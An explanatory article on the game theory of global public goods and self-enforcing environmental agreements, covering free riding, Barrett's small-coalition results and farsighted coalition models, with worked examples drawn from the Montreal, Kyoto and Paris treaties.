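# Game theory of global public goods and self-enforcing environmental agreements, and whether AI safety has the same structure

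## Why countries underprovide what benefits them all

A global public good benefits every country, whether or not that country helped provide it, and one country can enjoy it without leaving less for the others. A stable climate and an intact ozone layer are the standard examples. Both depend on many states making costly cuts in pollution, and no world government can order the cuts or collect the money for them. Economists and political scientists study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Much of their work concerns self-enforcing agreements, which are treaties that no party gains by leaving or breaking, even though no outside authority enforces them. More recently, some writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether caution in developing advanced AI is also a global public good.

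Most of the cases come from three treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits its members to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and restricts trade in those chemicals with non-members. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries and let them trade their allowances. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country sets its own emissions pledge and reports its progress, with no penalty for missing the target.

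### Public goods and shared resources

Economists define a public good as non-rival, meaning that one person's consumption leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that a supplier cannot keep anyone from using it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Paul Samuelson described the first property in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added the second a few years later. The ozone layer has both. It protects people in Chile from ultraviolet light without reducing the protection of people in Norway, and nobody could withhold that protection from Norway for failing to pay.

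Keeping boats away from a fish stock is hard, but fish differ from clean air in that every tonne one fleet lands is a tonne no other fleet can catch. Economists call such a stock a common-pool resource. States can partly enclose it by extending their national claims at sea, a remedy they lack for the air. Iceland extended its claim over its fishery from three miles to four in 1930, then to twelve in 1958, fifty in 1972 and two hundred in 1975, and other states eventually accepted the claim. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, estimates that wider national zones have brought most of the world's commercial fisheries under the control of single governments. But dividing the sea or sky into national zones does not protect a country from pollution that mixes evenly through the whole.

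Few goods fit the definition perfectly. *The Economist as Social Physician*, Hammond's history of Samuelson's theory, recounts that the economist Stephen Enke objected early on that highways, hospitals and police serve each user less well when others use them too. Samuelson agreed and said he had described an extreme case. Climate protection is much closer to that extreme than most of what governments provide.

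The atmosphere is also partly rival, since it can absorb only so much carbon before the climate changes, and one country's emissions use up room that another might have wanted. In this respect it resembles the shared pasture in Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Each herder gains by adding another animal because he keeps all the proceeds while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing, so together they ruin the land. Hardin was writing mainly about population growth, and he concluded that the answer was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon" rather than technology.

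### Where a country acting alone stops

A person should buy another loaf of bread as long as it is worth more to them than it costs. A unit of a public good serves everyone at once, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each person. Samuelson's 1954 condition therefore says that a public good should be provided up to the point where the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost, where "marginal" means "from one more unit".

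Knowing the condition for the optimum does not ensure that it is met. In his 1955 follow-up, *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure*, Samuelson said he had shown the "fatal inability" of any decentralised market or voting mechanism to reach the optimum. One reason, Hammond explains, is that people can understate what the good is worth to them and hope that others will pay. Enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to others is called free riding.

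A chapter on environmental treaties from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, puts numbers on the gap. It takes ten identical countries that can each abate a shared pollutant, abatement being a costly cut below what a country would otherwise emit. Each country's net benefit is

*wQ* − *cq*²/2

where *Q* is the total abatement of all ten, *q* is the country's own, *w* is what a unit of abatement anywhere is worth to each country, and *c* sets how fast the cost climbs. One more unit costs the country *cq*. With *w* at 10 and *c* at 0.25, a country that considers only itself abates until 0.25*q* equals 10, so it stops at 40 units. Samuelson's condition counts the benefit to all ten countries, which is 100 per unit, and so each should go on to 400. At 40 units each, every country has a net benefit of 3,800. At 400 each, every country has 20,000.

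If all ten countries abate 400 units each, any one of them can gain by dropping back to 40. Total abatement then falls by 360 units, so that country loses 3,600 in benefits but saves 19,800 in abatement costs, and its net benefit rises from 20,000 to 36,200. In this model, 40 units is a country's best choice whatever the other nine do, because each unit it abates is always worth 10 to it. Ten countries at 40 units each are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

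The loss from this failure varies widely between problems. In the FAO's example, the ten countries together lose 162,000. Where abatement is expensive and the damage slight, governments would do little even if they cooperated fully, so they lose little by failing to cooperate.

Under these assumptions, countries acting separately provide one *N*th of the best total, where *N* is the number of countries. Two countries provide half of it, ten provide a tenth, and 190 provide about half of one percent. Real countries are not identical, and a large one that receives a large share of the benefit has more reason to act alone. Still, the arithmetic illustrates a claim that Olson (1965) made in *The Logic of Collective Action* about groups in general, from trade unions to lobbies. He argued that rational, self-interested people will not act for their common interest unless the group is quite small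 or some coercion or other special device makes them do so. Elinor Ostrom notes that later writers called this the "zero contribution thesis".

One critic of Olson's claim, the sociologist Pamela Oliver, points out that larger groups also have more resources and more potential contributors. She holds that when theory and empirical research conflict, the theory is usually wrong. The FAO's model fits both Olson's claim and Oliver's point about larger groups. Adding countries raises the total they provide when acting separately, as Oliver would expect, but the total that would be best for them all rises faster, so the group falls further short of it.

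A country that cuts its pollution alone may also cause pollution to rise elsewhere, which economists call leakage. This can happen through trade, when some countries restrict a dirty industry and its output moves to countries that do not. It can also happen when each extra tonne of pollution does more harm than the one before, because a cut by one country then makes the next tonne less harmful and gives the others less reason to abate. (In the ten-country example a unit of abatement is always worth the same, so this second kind of leakage does not arise.) Leakage differs from free riding because a free rider may simply go on polluting as before, whereas leakage is an increase caused by another country's cut.

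### Three games

Two-player tables show the incentives more plainly than the ten-country model. The first table takes its numbers from a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example about two people and a radio station. Here, two countries, A and B, consider a joint project to cut pollution. The project is worth 100 to each of them and costs 150 in total. If both contribute, they split the cost, and if only one contributes, it pays the full amount. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

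| Prisoners' dilemma | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 25, 25 | −50, 100 |
| A does not | 100, −50 | 0, 0 |

If B contributes, A gets 100 by holding back and only 25 by contributing. If B does not, A gets 0 by holding back and loses 50 by contributing. So A holds back in either case, B reasons the same way, and both end with nothing, although each would get 25 if both contributed. Cooperation here needs enforcement. A court that fined any country more than 75 for failing to contribute would be enough, because contributing would then be the better choice whatever the other country did.

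Now let the cost fall to 80, with everything else as before.

| Chicken | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 60, 60 | 20, 100 |
| A does not | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

Each country would now gain from paying for the project alone if the other won't, but would rather the other paid. There are two Nash equilibria, one in which A pays and one in which B does, and the danger is that each waits for the other. The countries therefore need to agree on who pays. Once they agree that A will, neither gains by breaking the agreement. A promise to share the cost is less secure, because either country could get 100 instead of 60 by leaving the other to pay.

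In the last table, the project again costs 150, but it achieves nothing unless each country carries out its half, which costs 75.

| Assurance game | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 25, 25 | −75, 0 |
| A does not | 0, −75 | 0, 0 |

This is also called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who catch the stag only if they all stay at their posts. Nobody can gain by free riding, because there is no benefit unless everyone contributes. Both contributing is a Nash equilibrium, but so is neither contributing, and a country that doubts its partner will stay out rather than risk losing 75. To contribute, it needs to trust the other country or have some way to see that it is doing its half.

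Much of the dispute over environmental treaties is about which of these games countries are playing. Barrett holds that protecting the ozone layer, limiting climate change and sparing migratory tuna are all basically similar to the prisoners' dilemma. He criticises scholars who note that many international problems only require countries to match one another, as in the assurance game, and infer that cooperation is not very hard. But his classification depends on the payoffs. He acknowledges that if abatement by some countries made it cheaper for the rest, each would do more as the others did more, and the underlying game would no longer be a prisoners' dilemma. The game can also change depending on how countries' separate efforts combine.

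A game with two players and two choices is also a drastic simplification, and it can mislead when play is repeated. If the same players meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other does. Game theorists have proved that such threats can sustain full cooperation even in a prisoners' dilemma. Barrett doubts that this result applies to treaties. The proofs assume that the parties never renegotiate, but real ones do; members of the Montreal Protocol revised it several times in its first decade. Punishing a breach usually hurts the countries that do it, so they have a reason to strike a new bargain instead, and a country that foresees this has less to fear from breaking its word. If the parties can renegotiate, full cooperation among three or more players may be impossible to sustain.

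### Joining and complying

Within a country, citizens can apply Hardin's coercion by passing a law that courts can enforce. Sovereignty is the obstacle to doing this between countries. A state need not negotiate, sign or ratify a treaty, and one that has ratified can usually withdraw by giving notice. Canada gave notice under the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, and the United States did so under the Paris Agreement in 2019 and again in 2025. An injured state can take an offender to the International Court of Justice, but, as the FAO's chapter explains, nobody can force the offender to defend itself there or accept the court's punishment.

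A treaty can fail because countries decline to join or later leave, which breaks no promise, or because members don't do what they promised. Lawyers and diplomats have paid most attention to broken promises, which seem to be rare. Barrett argues that staying out is the more basic problem. A country has to comply only with treaties it belongs to, so strict penalties for cheating achieve little if a country can escape them by withdrawing.

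Barrett also argues that a treaty that can deter countries from staying out can deter its members from breaking the rules. The worst a member can plausibly do is behave as it would have outside the treaty. If the members can credibly threaten a penalty large enough to prevent that, they can also deter smaller breaches, which call for smaller penalties that cost less to impose. His example is Russia, which once threatened not to comply with the Montreal Protocol. The treaty didn't specify a penalty for non-compliance, but the other members signalled that they would restrict trade with Russia, the same sanction the treaty threatens against non-members, and by Barrett's account that was enough. The argument depends on the threat being credible, and for many treaties it is not.

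Full membership does not show that free riding has stopped, either. About 150 countries, nearly the whole membership of the United Nations at the time, signed the climate and biodiversity conventions of 1992. The FAO's chapter raises the question of whether the signatures meant full cooperation or only recorded what governments would have done anyway. Barrett describes treaties that every interested country joins because they demand so little, with each member providing too little of the good. In the example above, all ten countries could join a treaty requiring 40 units of abatement each, comply fully, and still emit as much as before.

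## The view that self-enforcing treaties stay small or achieve little

In the early 1990s economists began to study how many countries would join a treaty that requires more than they would do anyway. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, found that stable agreements exist but tend to include only a fraction of the countries negotiating. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found in two models that a treaty improves little on separate action when many countries share the resource. In the simplest case, three countries join, whether there are ten countries in total or two hundred.

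### The membership game

The basic model is a two-stage game. Each country first decides whether to join the treaty, and then the countries decide how much to abate. Signatories choose the abatement that maximises their joint net benefit, while each nonsignatory maximises its own. Countries can predict the outcome of the second stage when they decide whether to join.

To find how many countries will join a treaty, economists borrowed a test that Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues devised in 1983 for price-fixing cartels. Cartels have a similar weakness, because a firm outside the cartel benefits from the high price without limiting its own output. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability).

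A country applying these tests assumes that no other country will join or leave in response to its move, but it expects the members to change how much they abate. If a country leaves, each remaining member abates less because it has one fewer beneficiary to consider, and if a country joins, each member abates more. These changes are the treaty's only reward for joining and its only punishment for leaving. They are credible because the members are doing what suits them best at the new size, but they may be too weak to keep many countries in.

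### Why the fourth country stays out

The ten-country example used earlier comes from Barrett's report for the FAO, *The economics of international agreements* (1995), and it also shows the size at which a treaty stops gaining members. As before, each of *N* countries has a net benefit of *wQ* − *cq*²/2, and an outsider abates *w*/*c*. Members of a treaty with *k* countries count the benefit to all *k* of them, so each member abates *kw*/*c*.

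The algebra is easier with abatement measured in units of *w*/*c* (40 in the example) and net benefits in units of *w*²/*c* (400 in the example). Each outsider then abates 1 and each member abates *k*, which makes total abatement *k*² + *N* − *k*. Subtracting a member's cost of *k*²/2 leaves it with

*N* − *k* + *k*²/2

If it left, it would be an outsider to a treaty with *k* − 1 members, and would get

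*N* − (*k* − 1) + (*k* − 1)² − 1/2

The member stays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. That condition simplifies to

(*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0

which no treaty with more than three members can meet. *N* has cancelled out, so the limit is the same however many countries there are. For ten countries, the payoffs are as follows.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | World total |
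|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 | 95 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 112 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 185 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 455 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 500 |

If a treaty has two members, a third country gets 11.5 whether it joins or not, and Barrett assumes that an indifferent country joins. A fourth country would get 14 by joining and 15.5 by staying out, so the treaty stops at three members. That treaty raises the world total from 95 to 143. Full cooperation would raise it to 500, so the treaty achieves about 12% of the possible gain.

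The grand coalition, the treaty that includes every country, is far from self-enforcing. When one of its ten members leaves, the other nine each cut their abatement from 10 units to 9, so the leaver loses 9 in benefits. It loses another 9 in benefits by cutting its own abatement, but it saves 49.5 in abatement costs, which leaves it 31.5 better off.

*Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) explains the limit by splitting joining into two steps. First, the new member raises its abatement to the level of the existing members, for a net loss of (*k* − 2)²/2 in this example, where *k* is the number of members including the new one. Then all *k* members abate one more unit, and the new member gains 1/2. The gain is the same at every treaty size, but the loss grows quadratically with membership. The third country's loss is also 1/2, so it breaks even.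 The fourth loses 2 in the first step, and the tenth loses 32.

A three-member treaty accomplishes less as the number of countries grows. By Karp and Simon's formula, it would close about 0.03% of the gap in a world of 190 countries. Cheaper abatement raises every payoff in the table by the same proportion, so three countries still join and still achieve the same share of what is possible.

### Wide membership, small gains

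The number three depends on how costs and benefits rise with abatement. In Barrett (1997), *A Theory of International Cooperation*, membership can range from two countries to the whole world. Each country either cooperates or defects, and if *z* countries cooperate, each defector gets *bz* and each cooperator gets *dz* − *c*. Each cooperating country adds *b* to every defector's payoff and *d* to every cooperator's, and *c* is the fixed cost of cooperating. Barrett assumes that *c* is greater than *d*, so no country would cooperate alone.

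A treaty's *k* members do better by all cooperating than by all defecting only if *dk* is greater than *c*. Barrett finds that the stable membership is the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*. If one member left a treaty of that size, the rest would no longer gain by cooperating and would stop too. Once the treaty has that many members, any other country would be worse off joining.

In one of Barrett's examples there are 150 countries, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the cost of cooperating, *c*, is 149. All 150 countries join. Each pays 149 and receives 150, so the total gain is only 150. If cooperating costs 2.5 instead, full cooperation would produce a total gain of 22,125, but only three countries join, and members and free riders together gain 442.5, or 2% of that. Barrett concludes more generally that a self-enforcing treaty can include nearly every country only when the total gain from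 cooperating is small. Later writers call this the paradox of cooperation.

The three-member treaty in this comparison still produces 442.5, more than the universal treaty's 150. The paradox is about how much of the possible gain countries achieve.

The gain from cooperation can be small even when the problem is large. Barrett argues that it was small for the ozone layer because a ban on ozone-depleting chemicals was worth so much more than it cost. Every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country acted, which left less for a treaty to add. The Montreal Protocol still had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to non-members, and its trade restrictions helped with this.

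In this model, outsiders always do better than members, so each country would rather leave joining to others. But if too few join, an outsider gains by joining. The decision to join is therefore a game of chicken, even though the decision to cooperate is a prisoners' dilemma. When countries are identical, the model doesn't determine which ones will join. If they decide in turn, the early ones refuse, and the last few join because the treaty would otherwise fail. Differences between countries can determine membership more naturally, since those that gain most from a treaty have the most reason to join.

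### Punishments that members would carry out

The FAO report first considers the harshest threat that repeated play allows, in which one breach ends cooperation for good. In its ten-country example, a country that cheats on full cooperation gains 16,200 in the first year and loses 16,200 in every later year. The threat therefore deters any country that values next year's benefits at least half as much as this year's. This threshold is the same for any number of countries.

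Barrett's objection about renegotiation applies here, since all ten countries would have to accept 3,800 a year indefinitely when they could forgive the breach and return to 20,000. He therefore requires an agreement to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the countries that have to punish a breach must not prefer, as a group, to forgive it.

A punishment called Getting-Even can sometimes meet this requirement. After one breach, the offender has to cooperate for a round while all the others defect, and then everyone cooperates again. In that round each punisher gets *b* from the offender's effort and pays nothing. If the punishers resumed full cooperation at once, each would get *dN* − *c*. They will carry out the punishment only if *b* is at least that large, which means that the number of countries cannot exceed

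(*b* + *c*)/*d*

Suppose *b* and *d* are both 3 and *c* is 4. With three countries, the two punishers would get 3 each by punishing and 5 each by forgiving, so three countries cannot sustain full cooperation, though two could. In the 150-country example, each punisher gets 1 whether it punishes or forgives, so the threat to punish is just credible. Larger groups are harder to hold together because each punisher gives up more when it suspends cooperation. Having only some of the countries punish doesn't solve this, because the others would still be cooperating but receiving less than before, so they would want the punishers to return to the agreement.

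The FAO report finds the same pattern in a repeated game where each additional unit of abatement brings less benefit but costs the same. Up to 67 countries can sustain full cooperation when a unit costs 0.99. When it costs 0.65, up to 102 can, but the gain from cooperating is less than half as large. Cheaper abatement therefore makes large agreements easier in this model, though it makes them harder in the 150-country example. In both, large agreements go with small gains. The limits of 67 and 102 countries apply only to full cooperation, and the report notes that the model does not show what a larger group would do instead.

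The two versions of Barrett's theory also support his claim that free riding by outsiders limits cooperation more than cheating by members does. The membership game assumes that signatories comply, while in the repeated game punishment has to ensure that they do. When *b* equals *d*, the largest number of countries that can sustain full cooperation is the same in both games, so perfect compliance would not enlarge the treaty.

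### Which assumptions keep treaties small

In the examples above, outsiders abate the same amount whatever the members do. If each further cut instead brings less benefit than the last, outsiders respond to the members' cuts by cutting less themselves, which is called leakage. Members that set their targets first can then cut slightly less and leave outsiders to make up part of the difference. That makes membership less costly and can enlarge the treaty. In Barrett's simulations of such a case, anywhere from none to all of the countries joined, depending on the costs and benefits. With many countries, membership was high only when full cooperation would have achieved very little more than no cooperation.

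Other economists later found a flaw in Barrett's simulations, which let countries cut more pollution than they produced. Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis (2006) reformulated the model in terms of emissions, which could not fall below zero, and found that at most four countries would join a treaty if every country still emitted something. Santiago Rubio and Alistair Ulph (2006) showed that larger coalitions can be stable when some countries emit nothing.

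More recent work lets countries choose their emissions and their clean-up effort separately. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, find that large coalitions form when cleaning up is cheap, because outsiders then respond more strongly to what the members do. But countries would do most of this clean-up without a treaty. If cleaning up is expensive and the damage severe, a large coalition would have to remove more pollution than its members emit, which the paper treats as impossible. The paper argues that the paradox is much less surprising once costs and damages are modelled separately.

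Karp and Simon challenge the pessimistic result more directly. They prove that when benefits rise in proportion to total abatement, at most three countries join if marginal cost rises at a steady or increasing rate, and at most two if the rate is always increasing. Earlier models had all made this kind of assumption about marginal cost, but standard economics requires only that marginal cost not fall. If marginal cost climbs and then levels off over some range, a stable coalition can be any size.

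Their example involves a choice between coal, gas and solar power. To illustrate with simple numbers, suppose ten countries each emit one unit by burning coal, and a unit of abatement is worth 1 to every country. Switching to gas removes a fifth of a country's emissions and costs 0.3. Switching to solar removes all of them and costs 8. A ten-member treaty would choose solar, giving each member 10 − 8 = 2. If one member left, the other nine would do better with gas, and the leaver would get only 1.8 from their efforts. So all ten stay and achieve the whole possible gain.

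The result is delicate, though. If solar cost 8.25 instead of 8, each member would get 1.75 and could do better by leaving. A treaty in which only two countries switch to gas is also stable, so countries might settle on that one instead. If there were a hundred countries, the solar treaty would still have only ten members and achieve a tenth of the possible gain.

*Stable International Environmental Agreements* (2019), a paper from the University of Rostock, argues that large self-enforcing coalitions usually achieve very little unless they include everyone. An outsider will join a large treaty only if joining makes the existing members abate several times as much. Each earlier entrant must have had the same effect, so members of a partial coalition must still abate far below the level that would be best for the world. In one of the paper's cases, 23 of 100 countries join, and each abates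 about 5 × 10⁻⁶⁶ of that level.

A partial coalition can avoid this if marginal cost rises sharply at exactly the point its members have reached. This happens in the solar example because a country that has switched completely has nothing left to cut. The Rostock paper considers this unlikely in practice. It cites a greenhouse gas cost curve from the consultancy McKinsey, which is almost straight over a long range and then steepens. With a curve of that shape, the old limit of two or three members would roughly apply. Karp and Simon have shown that the limit isn't general, but their exception requires marginal cost to rise sharply at the right point.

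Most of these models also assume identical countries. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2013 that let countries differ. Large coalitions could then be stable, but only if they included countries that contributed little to the common good, so emissions were not much lower. Karp and Simon report that three laboratory studies from 2009 found moderate support for the prediction that few players join in the simplest version of the game.

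Grabisch and colleagues hold that these coalitions are small entirely because of the stability test, under which a country that leaves expects everyone else to stay. In the 1990s Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assumed the opposite, that one departure would end the treaty and every country would then act alone. Under that assumption, a country that left in the ten-country example would get 9.5 instead of 50, so nobody would leave. But the nine remaining countries could get 41.5 each by staying together and only 9.5 by acting alone, so they have little reason to end the treaty. Neither assumption allows for the possibility that one departure leads a few more members to leave before the rest settle on a smaller treaty. A farsighted country would consider that possibility before leaving.

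## The view that large treaties hold when countries look ahead

In the ten-country example, each country gets 50 under the full treaty. A country that leaves gets 81.5 if the other nine stay together, but 9.5 if the treaty collapses. Leaving therefore raises its expected payoff only if the chance of collapse is below about 44%. The standard stability test sets that chance to zero. Economists who expect larger treaties reject this assumption, though they disagree about what the remaining members would do.

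### If one departure ends the treaty

Chander and Tulkens, who assumed collapse, proposed a solution called the gamma-core. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group can divide its joint gains so that nobody breaks away. A division of the full treaty's gains is in the gamma-core if no country or group of countries could do better by leaving, assuming everyone left behind would act alone. Equal division is in the gamma-core in the ten-country example, because even nine countries leaving together would get only 41.5 each, and smaller groups would get less.

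When countries differ, those that must make expensive cuts but suffer little from pollution could lose by cooperating. Chander and Tulkens therefore added a transfer rule. The treaty reimburses each country for its extra abatement costs under full cooperation, and each country pays a share of the total equal to its share of the damage from one more unit of pollution. Suppose cooperation costs country A an extra 100 and country B an extra 300, and A suffers three-quarters of the damage. A should bear 300 of the 400, so it pays B 200. Chander and Tulkens proved that this division is in the gamma-core when damage rises in proportion to pollution.

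The view's weak point is still that the remaining members would lose by ending the treaty. According to Grabisch and colleagues, Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis called the expectation of collapse "phobic" and considered it as mistaken as the optimistic belief that nobody else would react.

### Working out where membership would settle

Mariotti and Ecchia (1997) made an early attempt at a middle course with a three-country model in *The Stability of International Environmental Coalitions with Farsighted Countries*, and found that foresight made self-enforcing cooperation possible in several kinds of situation. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, use foresight to bridge the cooperative and non-cooperative approaches. In their work, a country thinking of leaving considers whether its exit would lead others to leave too, and what the final membership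 would be.

We can answer this for the ten-country example by working up from the smallest treaty. At each size, we compare a member's payoff in the treaty with its payoff as an outsider to the next smaller treaty that holds. The table assumes that an indifferent country stays.

| Members | Each member gets | If one leaves, membership settles at | The leaver gets | Does the treaty hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
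| 2 | 10 | no treaty | 9.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 11.5 | 2 | 11.5 | Yes |
| 4 | 14 | 3 | 15.5 | No |
| 5 | 17.5 | 3 | 15.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 22 | 5 | 29.5 | No |
| 7 | 27.5 | 5 | 29.5 | No |
| 8 | 34 | 5 | 29.5 | Yes |
| 9 | 41.5 | 8 | 65.5 | No |
| 10 | 50 | 8 | 65.5 | No |

If one country left the five-country treaty, another would follow, and the first to leave would end up with only 15.5, so all five stay. An eight-country treaty holds for the same reason, since one exit would lead to two more. It raises the world total from 95 to 403, which closes about 76% of the gap between separate action and full cooperation, compared with 12% for the three-country treaty.

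A treaty of all ten countries does not hold, because a country that leaves can expect eight of the others to keep cooperating. Looking ahead keeps countries in a treaty only if the next smaller treaty that holds is much smaller. As in the basic model, whether a treaty of a given size holds does not depend on the total number of countries. The next size that holds after eight is twelve, so all countries would join in a world of twelve, but only eight would in a world of eleven. With 190 countries, the largest treaty that holds has 161 members and closes about 83% of the gap, compared with 0.03% for a treaty of three.

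The exact sizes depend on what countries do when they are indifferent between staying and leaving. A member of the three-country treaty gets a payoff of 11.5 either way. If indifferent countries leave, that treaty fails, and this changes every later step. The sizes that hold are then two, four, six and nine, and nine members close about 89% of the gap. Treaties can be large under either assumption, since the largest still has eight members if indifferent countries stay.

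The table also doesn't show how a small treaty would grow. An outsider to the three-member treaty would lose by joining alone, but if two outsiders joined together, each would get 17.5 instead of 15.5. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis examined such joint moves in another paper, *International environmental agreements* (2015), and found that the resulting treaties can again be much larger. A working-paper version of *International Environmental Agreements* adds that farsighted treaties are not always Pareto efficient, meaning that a different outcome could sometimes benefit some countries without harming any.

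Whether a large treaty holds also depends on how quickly other countries follow the first one out. Suppose countries leave the eight-member treaty one at a time, at yearly intervals. The first to leave gets 51.5 in the first year, 39.5 in the second and 29.5 from then on, instead of 34 every year. The later losses deter it only if it values next year's benefits at least 85% as much as this year's. De Zeeuw (2008), in *Dynamic effects on the stability of international environmental agreements*, combined farsighted membership decisions with emissions that adjust over time. In that model, large coalitions could be stable only if the costs of emissions were small relative to the costs of abatement. This is close to Barrett's paradox, since it limits large treaties to problems where pollution does comparatively little harm.

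### Several treaties at once

In the example, the two countries outside the eight-member treaty could form a treaty of their own. Each would abate two units instead of one and get 66 instead of 65.5, and the two treaties together would close about 80% of the gap. *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries* (Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg, 2022) allows any number of treaties to form in this way, in a model of the world economy and the climate.

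Countries in the model bargain in turn. One country proposes a treaty to a group, and if every country in the group accepts, they sign and leave the talks while the rest continue. A country that refuses can make the next proposal. Members of each treaty set a carbon price that reflects the damage to all of them, so larger treaties have higher prices. Countries in the smallest treaty do best, and they sign first.

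In the simplest version, oil and gas are the only energy sources, and governments value the future almost as much as the present. All *N* countries then sign a single treaty if

ln(*N*/*m*) < *k* − 1

where *k* is the number of treaties they would otherwise form and *m* is the size of the smallest. The left side is what a member of the smallest treaty gains from being able to emit more, and the right side is the damage to it from the higher emissions of all. Three countries would otherwise split into a pair and a single country. Since ln 3 is about 1.10, which is more than 1, they do not sign one treaty. Four countries would otherwise form two pairs, and ln 2 is only 0.69, so all four sign. Continuing upwards, the full treaty forms when there are 7, 13, 24, 44, 79 or 146 countries. A world of 195 countries splits into groups of 146, 44, 4 and 1.

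The original version of May 2022 claimed that with patient governments every treaty's size would be a Tribonacci number, which is the sum of the previous three numbers in its sequence. The revision of October 2023 limited this to worlds of fewer than 78 countries. (After 44 the Tribonacci sequence continues with 81, but the model gives 79.)

Vosooghi and colleagues then added coal and clean energy to the model and fitted it to data on the world economy. The results for 195 countries depend heavily on how much governments discount the future. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, the countries split into groups of 177, 15, 2 and 1, and on average they take account of 83% of the worldwide damage their emissions cause. At 1.5% a year, they form three groups of 64, with three countries acting alone, and that share falls to 32%. If only two countries cooperated, the share would be about 0.5%. The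 paper prints a figure of at most 0.02% for this case, which does not fit its own definition. A newer version, *Climate Coalitions with Sophisticated Policy Makers* (2025), still finds much larger coalitions than the standard test allows, alongside smaller ones.

These treaties are not self-enforcing in the sense used so far, because countries look ahead when deciding what to sign but are then bound permanently. Vosooghi and colleagues also consider agreements that countries can renegotiate, but a committee of all existing members must approve any change, and it would refuse to let a member leave to free ride. Real treaties seldom give members that power, and Canada needed nobody's approval to leave the Kyoto Protocol. The figures also come from dividing the world economy into 195 equal parts. Differences in capital and productivity do not change the sizes of the groups, but the model assumes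 that warming reduces every country's output by the same proportion.

### What countries expect from new talks

In *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, Karp and Sakamoto (2018) model treaties without binding signatures. In each period, any country can reopen the talks. The old treaty then lapses, and a new one forms for at least that period. Countries can't be sure how large the new treaty will be or which countries will join, but they hold the same beliefs about the probabilities.

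One of their cases has the same costs and benefits as the ten-country example, but with fifteen countries. If countries value the next period's benefits at less than 0.588 of this period's, talks always produce a three-member treaty, which the countries abandon and replace every period. More patient countries also abandon small treaties, but they sometimes reach a larger one, which they keep. Above 0.861, even a treaty of all fifteen can last.

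By Karp and Sakamoto's formula, a full treaty among ten countries can last only if they value the next period at about 0.79 of this one or more. Suppose they value it at 0.9. If one country leaves, it gets 81.5 for a period, and the other nine must then prefer new talks to carrying on with 41.5 each. They will prefer talks only if they think there is at least a 24% chance of restoring the full treaty, rather than ending up with another treaty of three. But if they think the chance is above 48%, leaving becomes attractive, because the leaver can expect full cooperation to resume soon. The treaty lasts only if the countries' shared belief lies between these limits, which Karp and Sakamoto call "sober optimism".

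This answers the objection to the gamma-core, because hope for a better treaty gives the remaining members a reason to end the current one. In another of Karp and Sakamoto's cases, greater damage from pollution makes large treaties easier to sustain, which is the reverse of Barrett's paradox. But both results depend on countries holding the right beliefs, which the model does not determine. In the fifteen-country case, if countries value the next period at 0.7 of this one, the lasting treaty can have five, six or seven members. A seven-member treaty can last only if countries put its chances at between 10.7% and 11.3%. Karp and Sakamoto suggest that ranges this narrow are less plausible, because a shock such as an election could easily push beliefs outside them.

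Supporters of this view see the variety of possible outcomes as a strength, because it could explain why similar negotiations sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. But it also makes the theory hard to test, because supporters can attribute failed talks to beliefs that nobody measured.

### Making exit costly

Grabisch and colleagues model treaty membership as changing one step at a time. A country joins or leaves if it would gain by doing so, and moves that bring larger gains are more likely to come next. In their example with four countries, pollution harms three, and every path ends in a treaty between two of those three. A treaty among all four fails because the unharmed country gains 1.424 by leaving.

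If leaving lowers a country's payoff by at least that much, for instance through a damaged reputation, the full treaty is stable. But that loss is nearly a third of the 4.5 that the fourth country gets outside the treaty, and it does not ensure that the full treaty forms. If one of the three vulnerable countries makes the first move, a pair forms and nobody else joins. In the model, this happens 81% of the time.

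Grabisch and colleagues argue that farsighted countries would choose a path on which the fourth country signs first and the other three then join. Dividing the gains would, on average, leave the vulnerable countries better off and the fourth no worse off. They use "farsighted" in a weak sense, though, since a country accepts any path that leaves it with at least what it would get alone. Once all four have joined, the cost of leaving would keep in even a country that ignored how the others would respond to its exit.

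### Whether governments reason this way

A country needs a lot of information to make the farsighted calculation. It will stay in the eight-member treaty if it predicts that exactly two others would leave after it did. If it expected only one to follow, it would leave, because outsiders to a six-member treaty get 39.5, more than it would get by staying. It therefore has to know what the others would gain at each treaty size and trust them to work through the same steps. Governments have reasons to hide or exaggerate their costs, and a country can't learn from the theory or the treaty text how others will resolve a tie.

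None of this work tests its predictions against how governments decided to join or leave a treaty. Karp and Sakamoto cite a history of the Montreal Protocol by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, who described surprising turns and important agreements shaped by chance. His account is more consistent with a model in which countries are unsure how talks will end than with one in which they can calculate the result.

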